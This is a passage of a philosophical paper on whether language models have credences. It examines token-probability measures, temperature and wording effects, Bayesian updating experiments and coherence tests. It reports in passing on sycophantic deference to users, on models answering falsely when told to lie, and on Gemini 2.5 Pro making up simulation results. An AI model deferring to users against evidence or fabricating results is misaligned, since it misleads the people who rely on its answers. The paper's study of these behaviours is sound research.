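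They leave out hedged replies on purpose. A person should say "I am certain" only if her credence is very high, and they think a model whose hedges don't match its credences may be violating a norm of coherence. To check this, we have to measure its credences without using its hedges. Otherwise the hedges would partly determine the credences we are checking them against. They propose splitting "I am quite sure that p" into "p" and "I am quite sure of it", and counting only the assertion of p.

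This is a good reason to keep the two measurements apart, but it doesn't answer Keeling and Street's objection. The split works for "I am quite sure that p" because someone who says it asserts p. It fails for "probably" because someone who says that Fincher probably directed the film has not asserted that he did, so there is no plain assertion to count. The cautious model still gets a ratio of 0.995. The ratio therefore measures confidence only when the model's unhedged replies are typical of its view. Researchers can check how much probability goes to hedges, and should distrust the ratio when most of it does.

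The definition also doesn't force credences to be coherent. If someone asks the model whether Fincher did *not* direct the film, the assent ratio might be 0.5, although it was 0.775 for the claim that he did. Hofweber and colleagues would say that such a model still has credences, but irrational ones. We say the same of people, whose credences in a claim and its negation often don't sum to 1.

### Temperature and sampling

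The assent ratio changes with the temperature. If "yes" and "no" are treated as single tokens, the odds of assent in the example are 0.62 to 0.18, or 3.44 to 1, and the ratio is 0.775. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 11.9 to 1, which raises the ratio to about 0.92. At a temperature of 2, the ratio falls to 0.65. When several tokens express assent or denial, the ratio also depends on how they share the probability, because the temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "sure" has 0.07. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio is 0.90 if "No" has all the negative probability, and 0.95 if "No" and "no" share it equally.

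Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature and unrestricted sampling. These settings make sense for a base model, since pretraining rewarded the network for getting the probabilities right at that temperature. Fine-tuning on human rankings instead rewards a model for good replies, and nothing in this training requires the probability of "Yes" to match how often "yes" is correct. A temperature of 1 is the natural convention for a chatbot, but it is harder to argue that it reveals the model's real confidence.

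If temperature were the only problem, we could still rank propositions by the model's confidence in them. With one token for assent and one for dissent, changing the temperature multiplies the log-odds of every proposition by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But choices can depend on the numbers themselves, since someone who needs a credence of at least 0.8 to act should act on 0.92 but not on 0.775.

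Answer frequencies also can't distinguish between high probabilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that the model Qwen3 had answered correctly in 30 samples out of 30. An answer with a probability of 0.95 will pass that test about one time in five. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, where a probability of 0.95 in a two-way choice corresponds to only 0.89 at a temperature of 1. When they added misleading context, such as peers who agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy on these questions fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. Other people's opinions are evidence, so a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily making a mistake. But if a stronger belief is one that is harder to give up, as Hofweber and colleagues hold, then a perfect record of answers is little evidence of how strong the belief is.

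### Uncertainty about words and uncertainty about facts

A model asked who directed *Fight Club* might give a probability of 0.5 to "David Fincher" and 0.5 to "It was David Fincher". It is undecided only about the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a measure called semantic entropy to capture this, which groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

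The sum runs over the groups c. If we treated the two answers as different, the entropy would be 0.69, the same as for a fair coin. But they belong to one group, which has probability 1, so the semantic entropy is 0.

Phrasing also affects multiple-choice tests in which each option is scored by the probability of its text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the options and used the version of each that the model gave the highest probability. For a small model on easy English science questions, this raised the log-likelihood of right options by 1.50 on average and that of wrong options by 1.79. Across the models and languages tested, the two increases typically differed by less than 0.3. So phrasing accounts for a large part of an option's raw probability, but much of its effect cancels out when we compare options. This supports using the assent ratio instead of the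 bare probability of "Yes", since the ratio is also a comparison.

The effect of rewording the question is harder to deal with. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, although they ask about the same proposition. A bridge principle that specifies one wording does so arbitrarily, even if that wording is "Is it the case that p?"

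How much this matters depends on how much the numbers change. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. One of them, P(True), is close to the assent ratio. After the model answers a question, the researchers ask it whether the answer is true and take the normalised probability of "True". They tried ten wordings of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared only cases where the model's answers meant the same thing. P(True) varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on one set of factual questions and 0.07 on another. The meaning of the answer made more difference. The gap in P(True) between answers with different meanings differed from the gap between equivalent answers by an average of 0.18 on the first set and 0.25 on the second.

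With a standard deviation of 0.05, a ratio of 0.775 would often rise above a threshold of 0.8 but rarely fall below 0.5. People's judgements of probability are also noisy, so variation on this scale wouldn't show that the model lacks credences. However, Xia and colleagues reworded only the instructions around the question, so their figures may understate the effect of rewording.

Other changes that should make no difference have larger effects. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) estimates a model's uncertainty in 24 scenarios, running each one twice. Ordinary paraphrases kept the estimate within a margin fixed in advance in 93.8 per cent of cases in one set of results and in all cases in the other. Moving the evidence to the front lowered these figures to 70.8 and 81.3 per cent. The order wouldn't affect an ideal agent's credence, because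 the shifts in log-odds add up to the same total.

The text before an answer can even change which answers the model seems surer of. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) scored the same answers after a bare question and after a prompt that asked for both an answer and a confidence. For each prompt, it measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Changing the prompt shifted this measure in the same direction in all 20 settings. The measure depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the prompt must have changed the ranking. Converting the scores to another scale could not undo that, though it could undo a change of temperature in a simple yes-or-no case.

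One response is to average over many wordings. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, did this for whole answers. They paraphrased questions such as who became British prime minister after Arthur Balfour, pooled a model's answers to the different versions, and used the spread of those answers to predict whether an answer was right. With 12 answers per trivia question from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a right answer had an 83.5 per cent chance of looking more certain than a wrong one when all 12 came from a single wording, and an 87.4 per cent chance when they came from four.

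Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's answers was due to wording, by sampling six answers to each of two wordings of a question. Even if wording had no effect, about 17 per cent of the variation would fall between the two sets of answers by chance. On trivia questions, the figure was 34 per cent for the base version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and 38 per cent for the fine-tuned chat version. The difference was larger on a second set of questions, with 25.5 per cent for the base version and 32.1 per cent for the chat version. These models are old and small, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but the comparison suggests that fine-tuning can make a model's probabilities depend more on how a question is worded.

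An average depends on which wordings we include and how we weight them. Cox and colleagues assume that every wording counts equally, and nothing about the model seems to make that the correct choice. Keeling and Street briefly consider combining answers across rewordings, and say we would need an independent reason to expect the result to reflect credences. This is a serious objection to defining a credence as the average, but it is less serious if we only want to estimate a credence, because several imperfect measurements can be better than one even when no weighting is uniquely right.

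### Answering to text and answering to truth

Hofweber and colleagues think that base models generally lack beliefs, so there would be no strength of belief for the ratio to measure. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a base model's internal states represent the world, but they argue that a representation is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective. If Ruth believed that Saturday's match would be sunny and it rained, she was mistaken, but if she only imagined a sunny match, nothing was wrong with her daydream.

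On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the states inside a base model are correct if they help it predict text. If the model predicts text best by using a simplified picture of the world that is false in places, the falsehood isn't a defect, because the picture does what it is supposed to do. A true picture would probably help too, but its truth would matter only as a means to good prediction. Their argument doesn't commit the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe, because it allows that the model has estimates about things other than text. It denies only that truth is the standard for judging those estimates.

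Training for truthfulness can change this. When human raters reward a model for truthful replies, fine-tuning favours internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth can become part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues mention other routes, such as connecting a model to a camera or pretraining it on text that developers selected because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough. They concede that raters reward replies they believe are true, and they leave open exactly what it takes for a state to have truth as its standard.

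If they are right, the standard explains why a model's credences should be coherent. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative. The Brier score, for example, penalizes each credence by its squared distance from the truth. The model with a credence of 0.775 that Fincher directed the film and 0.5 that he did not gets a total penalty of 0.30 if he did and 0.85 if he did not. Credences of 0.6375 and 0.3625 would reduce these penalties to 0.26 and 0.81. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to avoid the incoherent pair, but a base model that has learned from people who contradict each other does not.

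A functionalist need not accept this condition, because the role of a credence consists of its causes and effects, not its purpose. We can distinguish believing from imagining by their effects. Ruth's daydream of sunshine doesn't make her leave her umbrella at home. Some functionalists define a state by its purpose, as we say that a heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to pump, and they could accept the condition. But it has an odd consequence. Suppose two companies train identical networks in the same way on the same true text, which one company selected because it was true and the other got by accident. The finished networks are identical and respond to evidence and make choices in the same way, yet on this view only the first company's network could have beliefs in virtue of its training text. A functionalist who defines credences by their causes and effects should say that both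 networks have credences or neither does.

The distinction between text and truth is still a useful caution when interpreting token probabilities. If we tell a base model that it is reading a forum for people who think the Earth is flat, the probability of "Yes" after "Is the Earth flat?" should go up. The increase shows that the model is predicting a different kind of writer, but its estimate of the Earth's shape may not have changed. Fine-tuning gives the model a more consistent voice and, if it rewards truthfulness, should bring the probability of "Yes" closer to an estimate of the truth. But as we saw with temperature, it also weakens the reason for treating token probabilities as estimates. Fine-tuned models therefore have a better claim to beliefs than base models, even though their token probabilities are less meaningful.

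### The credence itself or a reading of it

When people say that a model's credence is 0.775, they might mean that the token probabilities *are* the credence, as Hofweber and colleagues' formula suggests if taken as a definition. Or they might mean that the probabilities are evidence of a credence that exists independently of them, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature.

If the ratio is the credence, a user could make the model more confident of everything it already leans towards by lowering the temperature, and two wordings of a question that gave different ratios would reveal different credences in the same proposition. A defender could reply that credences belong to instances, and that a model with a different question in its context window is a different instance. But a credence in rain is supposed to affect what a model does even when nobody has asked it about rain.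 When the model advises Ruth on whether to take an umbrella, it may never compute the probability of "Yes" as an answer to "Will it rain?", in which case that probability can't cause the advice. We could instead define the credence as the ratio the model *would* give if asked. That ratio exists for every proposition, but it only describes how the model would reply, and a functionalist wants to know which state causes both the reply and the advice.

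The definition also fails when a model lies. If a user instructs a model to answer every question falsely, it may give a very low probability to "Yes" when asked whether Paris is in France. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only what they call revealed belief and won't work for models that have developed the ability to lie. They doubt that we can make sense of what such a model believes apart from the text it produces. A functionalist can make sense of this, at least in principle. To answer falsely on a wide range of subjects, the model must keep track of what is true, and the state that does this could still guide its inferences and other choices. That state, if it exists, is a better candidate for the credence than the probability of "Yes".

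If the ratio is only a reading of the credence, it can be wrong and still be useful. For example, a base model might have a credence of 0.9 in some surprising fact. It might also think there is an 80 per cent chance that the person answering in the text is well informed and will give the correct answer, and a 20 per cent chance that he shares a popular misconception and will say "No". The probability of "Yes" would then be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Someone who took 0.72 to be the credence would underestimate the model's confidence, but if they knew how likely the model thought the person was to be well informed, they could divide by 0.8 and recover 0.9. To treat the ratio as a reading, we need some account of how the credence affects the probability of the reply. Keeling and Street find no such account for answer frequencies, and we need one just as much for token probabilities.

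We can test whether the ratio of token probabilities behaves as a credence should, for example by responding to evidence. We can also compare it with the probability the model reports in words. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that, for the best models, a single report recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many responses. But reports are also inexact. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), their average standard deviation was about 0.10 when researchers repeated the same prompt.

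## Do a model's probabilities change with evidence as credences should?

Ruth's credence in rain rose from 0.3 to 0.63 because she saw dark clouds. A language model's probability for rain could rise by the same amount in several ways. A user could mention the clouds, the developers could train the model on more weather reports, or a researcher could alter the weights until the probability reached 0.63. The updating clause requires a credence to move with the strength of the evidence, and whether a model satisfies it depends on which kind of change we look at.

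### Reading, training and editing

When a model reads something new in its context window, its weights stay the same and only its activations and token probabilities change. This resembles conditionalization. Ruth moved to the credence in rain that she already had on the supposition of clouds, and a model's weights likewise fix in advance the probability it will give to "Yes" after any text, including one that mentions clouds. The change in the model's probability counts as updating if its size fits the probabilities the model gives to clouds on wet and dry days, which experimenters can check. The effect lasts only while the text stays in the window, so the updated credence, if there is one, belongs to that instance of the model.

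Further training changes the weights. Each step makes the training text a little more probable, by an amount that depends on how badly the model predicted it and on a step size that the developers choose. Text that the model already predicts well has little effect, which faintly resembles updating. But if developers train a model on the same weather report ten times, its probabilities shift further each time, whereas Ruth would learn nothing from rereading a forecast. Developers can also reward a reply whether or not there is any evidence for it. It therefore makes more sense to regard training as the source of a model's initial credences and habits of updating than as updating itself. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes fine-tuning that teaches a model how to revise its probabilities when it later meets new information.

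Researchers can edit a model without giving it any evidence, by finding the weights that affect a particular claim and changing them until the model affirms or denies it. Suppose a pill raised Ruth's credence in rain to 0.63, the same credence she would have had after seeing the clouds. She would still take her umbrella, but she would not have updated on evidence. Similarly, an edited state could still be a credence. Whether the change spreads to related claims is a question about inference.

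Hofweber and colleagues also deny that fine-tuning and editing are updating, because both are external modifications and not the model's own response to reasons. A functionalist can accept external causes, since clouds are external to Ruth too. But the clouds change her credence through her opinions about how likely clouds are on wet and dry days, and an edit bypasses any such opinions.

### Can a language model have evidence?

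Hofweber and colleagues go further and argue that the Bayesian norm of updating does not yet apply to language models in any form. People get evidence by observing the world or communicating with others, but a language model has no perception. Training it on pictures from comic books as well as text would not give it perception, because the pictures lack the right connection to the world. Feeding it images from a camera might, but until someone has worked out how, they find it hard to make sense of a language model having evidence. They do think that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences after any change, whatever its cause.

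This argument is weakest when evidence comes from what other people say. If Ruth's sister writes to a friend abroad that the sky over the cricket ground is black, the friend has evidence about the match. A model that reads the same sentence in its context window gets the same information in much the same way. The sister might be mistaken or lying, but the friend faces that risk too. Models that run programs also read the output, which nobody wrote to persuade them. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the friend treats the sentence as a report about the sky, while a base model treats it as text to continue. However, they accept that fine-tuned models may have beliefs about the world, so they cannot give this reply for those models.

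Their claim is also about what a model ought to do, whereas the updating clause concerns what it does, so a functionalist can set the norm aside and look at the probabilities. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, put the results of biased coin flips into models' prompts. The models often began with a poor estimate of the bias but then broadly followed Bayesian updating, and most of their remaining error came from the poor initial estimate. The flips also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. This is good evidence that text in the context window can function as evidence for a model. It is weaker evidence that models have credences about the world, because a list of flips is also a pattern in text, which a model could continue well without any opinion about a coin.

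### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating on a wider range of topics. They studied base models and used token probabilities as candidate credences, multiplying them for phrases of several tokens. They compared claims in pairs because the ratio of two probabilities doesn't require a list of every claim the evidence might bear on, which nobody could produce.

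One of their categories is novelists. Here is the procedure for Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, with invented probabilities:

1. The experimenters give the model a line or two of conversation about literature, followed by "My favourite author is". The model gives 0.02 to "Jane Austen" and 0.02 to "William Shakespeare", so the prior ratio is 1.
2. They give it "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading", and it gives 0.0009 to "social observers". With Shakespeare's name in place of Austen's, it gives 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 9, and its logarithm, 2.20, is the expected update.
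3. They give it "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is". It gives 0.03 to Austen and 0.01 to Shakespeare, a ratio of 3. The logarithm has gone from 0 to 1.10, so the observed update is 1.10.
4. They repeat this for every pair of authors, piece of evidence and opening conversation.

If these were the only two authors, the model's credence in Austen would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 should have raised it to 0.9, so the model made half the update it should have, measured in log odds.

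The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates. It is 1 if the observed updates are exactly proportional to the expected ones and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Imran and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the test material for ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons for each model they tested. They preferred a correlation to a measure of average error because a model that gave every token the same probability would have no error, since its expected and observed updates would both be zero.

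A correlation has a blind spot too, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way would have a BCC of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the update gradient, the slope of the line that best fits observed updates to expected ones. An ideal agent would have a gradient of 1, and the model in the Austen example has made an update that fits a gradient of 0.5. The smaller and larger models that they list from each family had these results:

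| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Update gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

Larger models updated more consistently. The correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters (the model's weights) was 0.906. The BCC also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability, but didn't rise significantly as the Pythia models trained for more steps. Every model updated too little. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, a gradient of 0.482 would take a credence of 0.5 to 0.74, and a gradient of 0.295 would take it to 0.66.

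The observed update depends on one order of the two sentences and the expected update on the other, so the test in effect checks whether order matters. With the author's name first, the probabilities of the whole text in the example are 0.02 × 0.0009 for Austen and 0.02 × 0.0001 for Shakespeare, a ratio of 9 to 1. With the name last, the ratio is 3 to 1. The two updates are equal only if the ratio is the same in both orders, and neither the design of a language model nor good prediction of text guarantees that. People who name their favourite author first may write differently from people who name the author last, so a perfect predictor of text might have a BCC below 1.

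Imran and colleagues do not know why the gradients are so low. They found that a model's gradient was lower when the evidence was a less probable piece of text, and suspect that the low gradients are connected with their evidence being much less probable than the names it bears on. Noise could also be part of the explanation, because noisy measurements of the expected updates would make the fitted line too flat even for a model that updates fully. In the extreme case where this noise causes all the scatter, the true gradient is the measured one divided by the square of the BCC. That would raise the larger Qwen model's gradient from 0.48 to 0.87, which is still under-updating. It would raise the gradients of the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models above 1, so the case for under-updating is weaker for them.

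All of these are base models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots. Imran and colleagues also warn that they don't know whether token probabilities are a good guide to the beliefs a model would act on.

### Under-updating in people

People update too little as well. In Edwards's experiment with the bags of chips, the eight red and four blue chips should have raised the log-odds that the bag was the mostly red one by 3.39. People who answered between 0.7 and 0.8 raised them by only 0.85 to 1.39, which is 25 to 41 per cent of the correct update. The models in the table made 30 to 48 per cent of it. The comparison is rough, because Edwards calculated the correct update from the contents of the bags, while Imran and colleagues calculated it from each model's own likelihoods. But the models' shortfall is about the same size as people's, so it doesn't count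 against the models having credences.

Some models also make errors that people don't. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people and models on questions about gender and occupation, such as whether a pilot is a man. Asking for the likelihoods before the prior and posterior changed the models' reported probabilities but not people's. The models also had a higher prior than people did that men are pilots. A high prior is compatible with perfect updating, but the effect of question order reflects a fault either in the updating or in how the questions measure it.

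### Moving too far

Other experiments have found the opposite error, overreaction to new evidence. Researchers test for it using the fact that a rational agent's expected future credence equals her current one. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.3 that tomorrow morning will be rainy, and thinks there are clouds on 80 per cent of rainy mornings and 20 per cent of dry ones. She then expects clouds with probability 0.38. If she sees them, her credence in rain will rise to 0.63, and if she doesn't, it will fall to 0.10. The average of these, weighted by 0.38 and 0.62, is her current credence of 0.3. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Someone whose high credences usually fall and whose low ones usually rise is overreacting, because she gives too little weight to what she already knew.

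*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) estimated the beliefs of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, while the models chose experiments. The beliefs moved too much, mostly at the first step, where the new data seemed to overwrite the prior. Later updates were closer to the right size. *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* had already reported violations of the martingale property in models that learned from examples in the prompt.

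A model can also neglect one kind of evidence while overreacting to another. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and elicited 1,084 of its beliefs about the hands. These were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's bets implied together. The model also neglected base rates, or how common each type of hand is to begin with. People make both errors. Edwards called their under-updating conservatism, and psychologists have documented their neglect of base rates. Language models therefore don't always under-update, and the size of their errors seems to vary with the model, the task and how researchers elicit the probabilities.

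### Checking a model against its own likelihoods

An experimenter rarely knows the right likelihood ratio for a piece of everyday evidence, so many studies elicit it from the model. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, elicited priors and likelihoods from models for a fixed set of four hypotheses, multiplied them, and compared the result with the beliefs the models reached after seeing the evidence. They call the difference the information processing gap, and it is zero for exact Bayesian updating. Of the several ways they had a model take in evidence, some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned.

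The rules of thumb often did better than exact Bayesian calculation on the task the beliefs were for, which would be impossible if the elicited likelihoods were right. Suppose Ruth says that clouds are four times as likely on a wet day as on a dry one, but they are actually ten times as likely. If she sees clouds and her credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 0.81, she has updated correctly despite misstating the ratio. An experimenter who uses her stated figure will conclude that she overreacted, because it implies a credence of 0.63.

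Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. For a functionalist, the result also raises doubt about whether the elicited likelihoods are the ones that produce the update. If a model's stated view of the clouds plays no part in how it responds to them, the gap measures a difference between two of its outputs and is little evidence about the state that changes. The same doubt applies to Imran and colleagues' gradients, which depend on token probabilities for long, improbable phrases.

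In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) avoided the problem in one of their two experiments by supplying the likelihoods. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six laboratory tests, gave the model the prior, the full statistical description of each class and the test results, and asked it for the probability of each class. In the other experiment, a game of twenty questions about animals, they checked each model against its own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal.

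Without a reasoning mode, none of the models updated accurately in either setting. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was more than 0.3 lower than that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or tests. On the proteins, the newer models often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, they came close to exact answers on the simpler protein problems, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, was mostly consistent over ten questions about animals. On harder protein problems, which have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but made up the results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answers.

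A model can calculate a probability correctly without updating any credence of its own. A student can likewise work out in an exam that a bag has a 0.97 probability of being the mostly red one without having any opinion about a real bag. The protein problems resemble the exam, since the prompt contains everything the model needs and is its only source of information about the proteins. The game about animals is closer to updating, because the model has to rely on what it already treats as likely. It is also the harder test for reasoning models, whose consistency there was good but not exact.

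The models' use of written reasoning should not count against them. If Ruth worked out her new credence on paper and then relied on the result, it would be her credence. A functionalist can likewise say that the instance has updated, if the instance includes the text it has added to its context window. But the figure it writes is a reported probability, and the instance may not rely on it, just as a person can do a sum correctly and go on acting on her old opinion.

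An experimenter who takes a model's prior from one conversation and its posterior from another may also mistake inconsistency between conversations for a failure to update. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would score above various marks. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked in a single conversation, Gemini's answers broke them in about 10 per cent of cases, and Gemma's in one case out of 30.

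### True, irrelevant and conflicting evidence

A cruder test asks only whether confidence moves in the right direction. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave models questions with different kinds of accompanying text and recorded their accuracy and confidence. They used reported probabilities, token probabilities and repeated sampling. The averages for reported probabilities on a set of science questions were:

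| Text with the question | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| True | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Irrelevant | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
| Conflicting with the truth | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| True, plus some conflicting sentences | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |

True evidence raised confidence for every model, question set and method. Irrelevant text, taken from a different question, should have left confidence unchanged, but it lowered GPT-3.5's from 0.851 to 0.714. Accuracy also fell, from 0.67 to 0.53, so the irrelevant text was making the model's answers worse. A small drop in confidence might be excusable, since a reader who is given a passage as evidence may suspect that it bears on the question in a way they have missed. Adding conflicting sentences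 to true ones made almost no difference to confidence, although it should have lowered it at least slightly.

The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret, because each confidence figure applies to the answer the model has just given. In an illustration from Kim and colleagues, a model given true evidence answers that animal cells use mitochondria to convert food into energy, with a confidence of 0.9. Given conflicting evidence, it answers "chloroplasts", with a confidence of 0.8. The reported confidence drops by only 0.1, but if the model now gives 0.8 to chloroplasts, its credence in mitochondria can coherently be at most 0.2. The log-odds of mitochondria have then fallen by at least 3.58, a very large update.

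This confusion probably explains the study's strangest result. On a set of arithmetic word problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. The model may have adopted the wrong solution in the text and become confident in it. If so, it responded to the evidence but misjudged the source. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to ask for the probability of the same claim before and after presenting the evidence, as Imran and colleagues did.

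Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of true evidence, for example by attributing it to a reputable authority or to an anonymous post online. Reported confidence was higher with the stronger evidence, as the updating clause requires. The methods gave different results when the right answer in the text was based on a guess or a vague memory. Token probabilities and repeated sampling then showed slightly more confidence than with no text, but reported probabilities showed no significant difference. Whether models respond properly to weak evidence therefore depends on which of these measures we treat as the model's credence.

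### Is a user's disagreement evidence?

Models often give way when a user disagrees with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Giving way can be rational. Suppose someone who is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question says the answer is yes. That opinion is four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, so it should add 1.39 to the log-odds, the same as Ruth's clouds. It should add 0.41 if the speaker is right 60 per cent of the time, and nothing if he is no better than chance or is only repeating an opinion he has already given.

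Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the two by varying who held an opinion. They asked models for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, for example how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They asked again after adding that a named third party believed the outcome would occur, and a third time with "I" in place of the name. All their figures are probabilities that the models reported, which they treat as behavioural commitments without assuming that any inner state corresponds to them.

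Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, added 0.15 to the log-odds when the user stated the opinion, which would take a probability of 0.5 to 0.54. GPT-4o mini added 0.40, about right for a speaker who is correct 60 per cent of the time. It added 0.32 when the opinion came from the third party, so it was mainly treating the opinion as testimony. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 added 1.16 for the user and nothing for the third party, which would be right if an unknown user were correct 76 per cent of the time and an unknown third party did no better than chance. Nothing about the tasks justifies that difference, and deference to the user is the obvious explanation.

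A user can be a better source than a stranger, for example about his own plans, and a model that gives his opinion extra weight is then updating correctly. This doesn't justify Llama's giving the user's opinion extra weight, since the user in these prompts had no special knowledge of the negotiations or the moral questions. But when a user does know more, the difference between the effects of his opinion and a third party's doesn't measure pressure alone.

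Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each model's reported probability was from the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. The typical error was between 0.2 and 0.45 even with no opinion in the prompt, so these models were already poor Bayesians. When a model had moved too far on the evidence, a user's agreement made the error worse. When it had moved too little, agreement usually reduced the error, because deference happened to push the model towards the right figure. But Atwell and colleagues calculated the right figure without counting the user's opinion as evidence, so any weight a model gives to the opinion counts as error or accidental improvement, even if the opinion deserved that weight.

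Training can reduce deference without teaching a model how much weight an opinion deserves. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama on its own most Bayesian answers, the extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model now treated the two speakers more alike, but it gave both opinions a good deal of weight despite having no information about either speaker.

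A better experiment would vary how reliable the speaker is. If a model's probability moves further for a meteorologist than for a child, and doesn't move when the same person repeats himself, the model is treating the opinion as evidence. If it moves further for someone who sounds upset, the model is responding to pressure. Even then, what a model reports may change without its credence changing, just as people often say "perhaps you're right" to end an argument. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of games, beliefs that researchers read from inside the models updated in a more Bayesian way than the beliefs the models stated.

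## Do a model's probabilities guide its inferences?

The clouds raised Ruth's credence in rain, which in turn raised her credence that the organisers would cancel the match. The inference clause requires any credence to influence others in this way, but most studies of language models test only the weaker condition that a model's probabilities fit together at one time. A model can meet that condition without making any inference.

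### Two premises and a conclusion

Suppose a village match will go ahead if and only if the pitch is dry and the visiting team turns up. Someone who has a credence of 0.8 in the first condition and 0.9 in the second, and treats them as independent, should have a credence of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 that the match will go ahead. Even without independence, her credence should still be between 0.7 and 0.8. The upper limit is 0.8 because the match requires a dry pitch, and the lower limit is 0.7 because the chance that at least one condition fails is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Only the lower limit applies to a conclusion that could also be true for other reasons, such as that somebody will play cricket in the village that day.

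Imagine two models that both give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.72. Model A works out the third figure from the other two. Model B learned all three separately, from a newspaper that printed them. We cannot tell the models apart by comparing the three figures. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* includes a test that makes this kind of comparison. It checks whether a reported probability equals the right weighted average of the model's conditional probabilities, as Ruth's credence in a cancellation does.

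Then a user says that someone left a sprinkler on overnight, and both models lower the probability of a dry pitch to 0.4. Model A lowers the probability of a match to 0.36. Model B leaves it at 0.72, which is now incoherent because the match requires a dry pitch and so can't be more probable than one. Even Model A's answer wouldn't be conclusive evidence that it reasoned from the state of the pitch if it had learned separately that sprinklers lead to cancellations. The best experiments therefore change a model's view of a claim whose consequences it has not already learned.

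### Spreading a new fact by self-training

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small networks from scratch on an artificial language, so they controlled everything the networks had read. The language has 200 names and two predicates, which state that one thing comes before or after another in an ordering. If a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c. They measured a network's credence that a comes before b by hiding the predicate in a sentence about a and b and taking the probability the network assigned to "before".

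Betz and Richardson trained each of 60 networks on 100,000 texts by 15 simulated authors. Each author was consistent, but the authors disagreed with one another outside a shared core of beliefs. After training, a network's credences in a claim and its negation added up to 1. Betz and Richardson also checked whether the credence in a conclusion was at least the product of the credences in its two premises, but some networks violated this condition in more than 15 per cent of cases.

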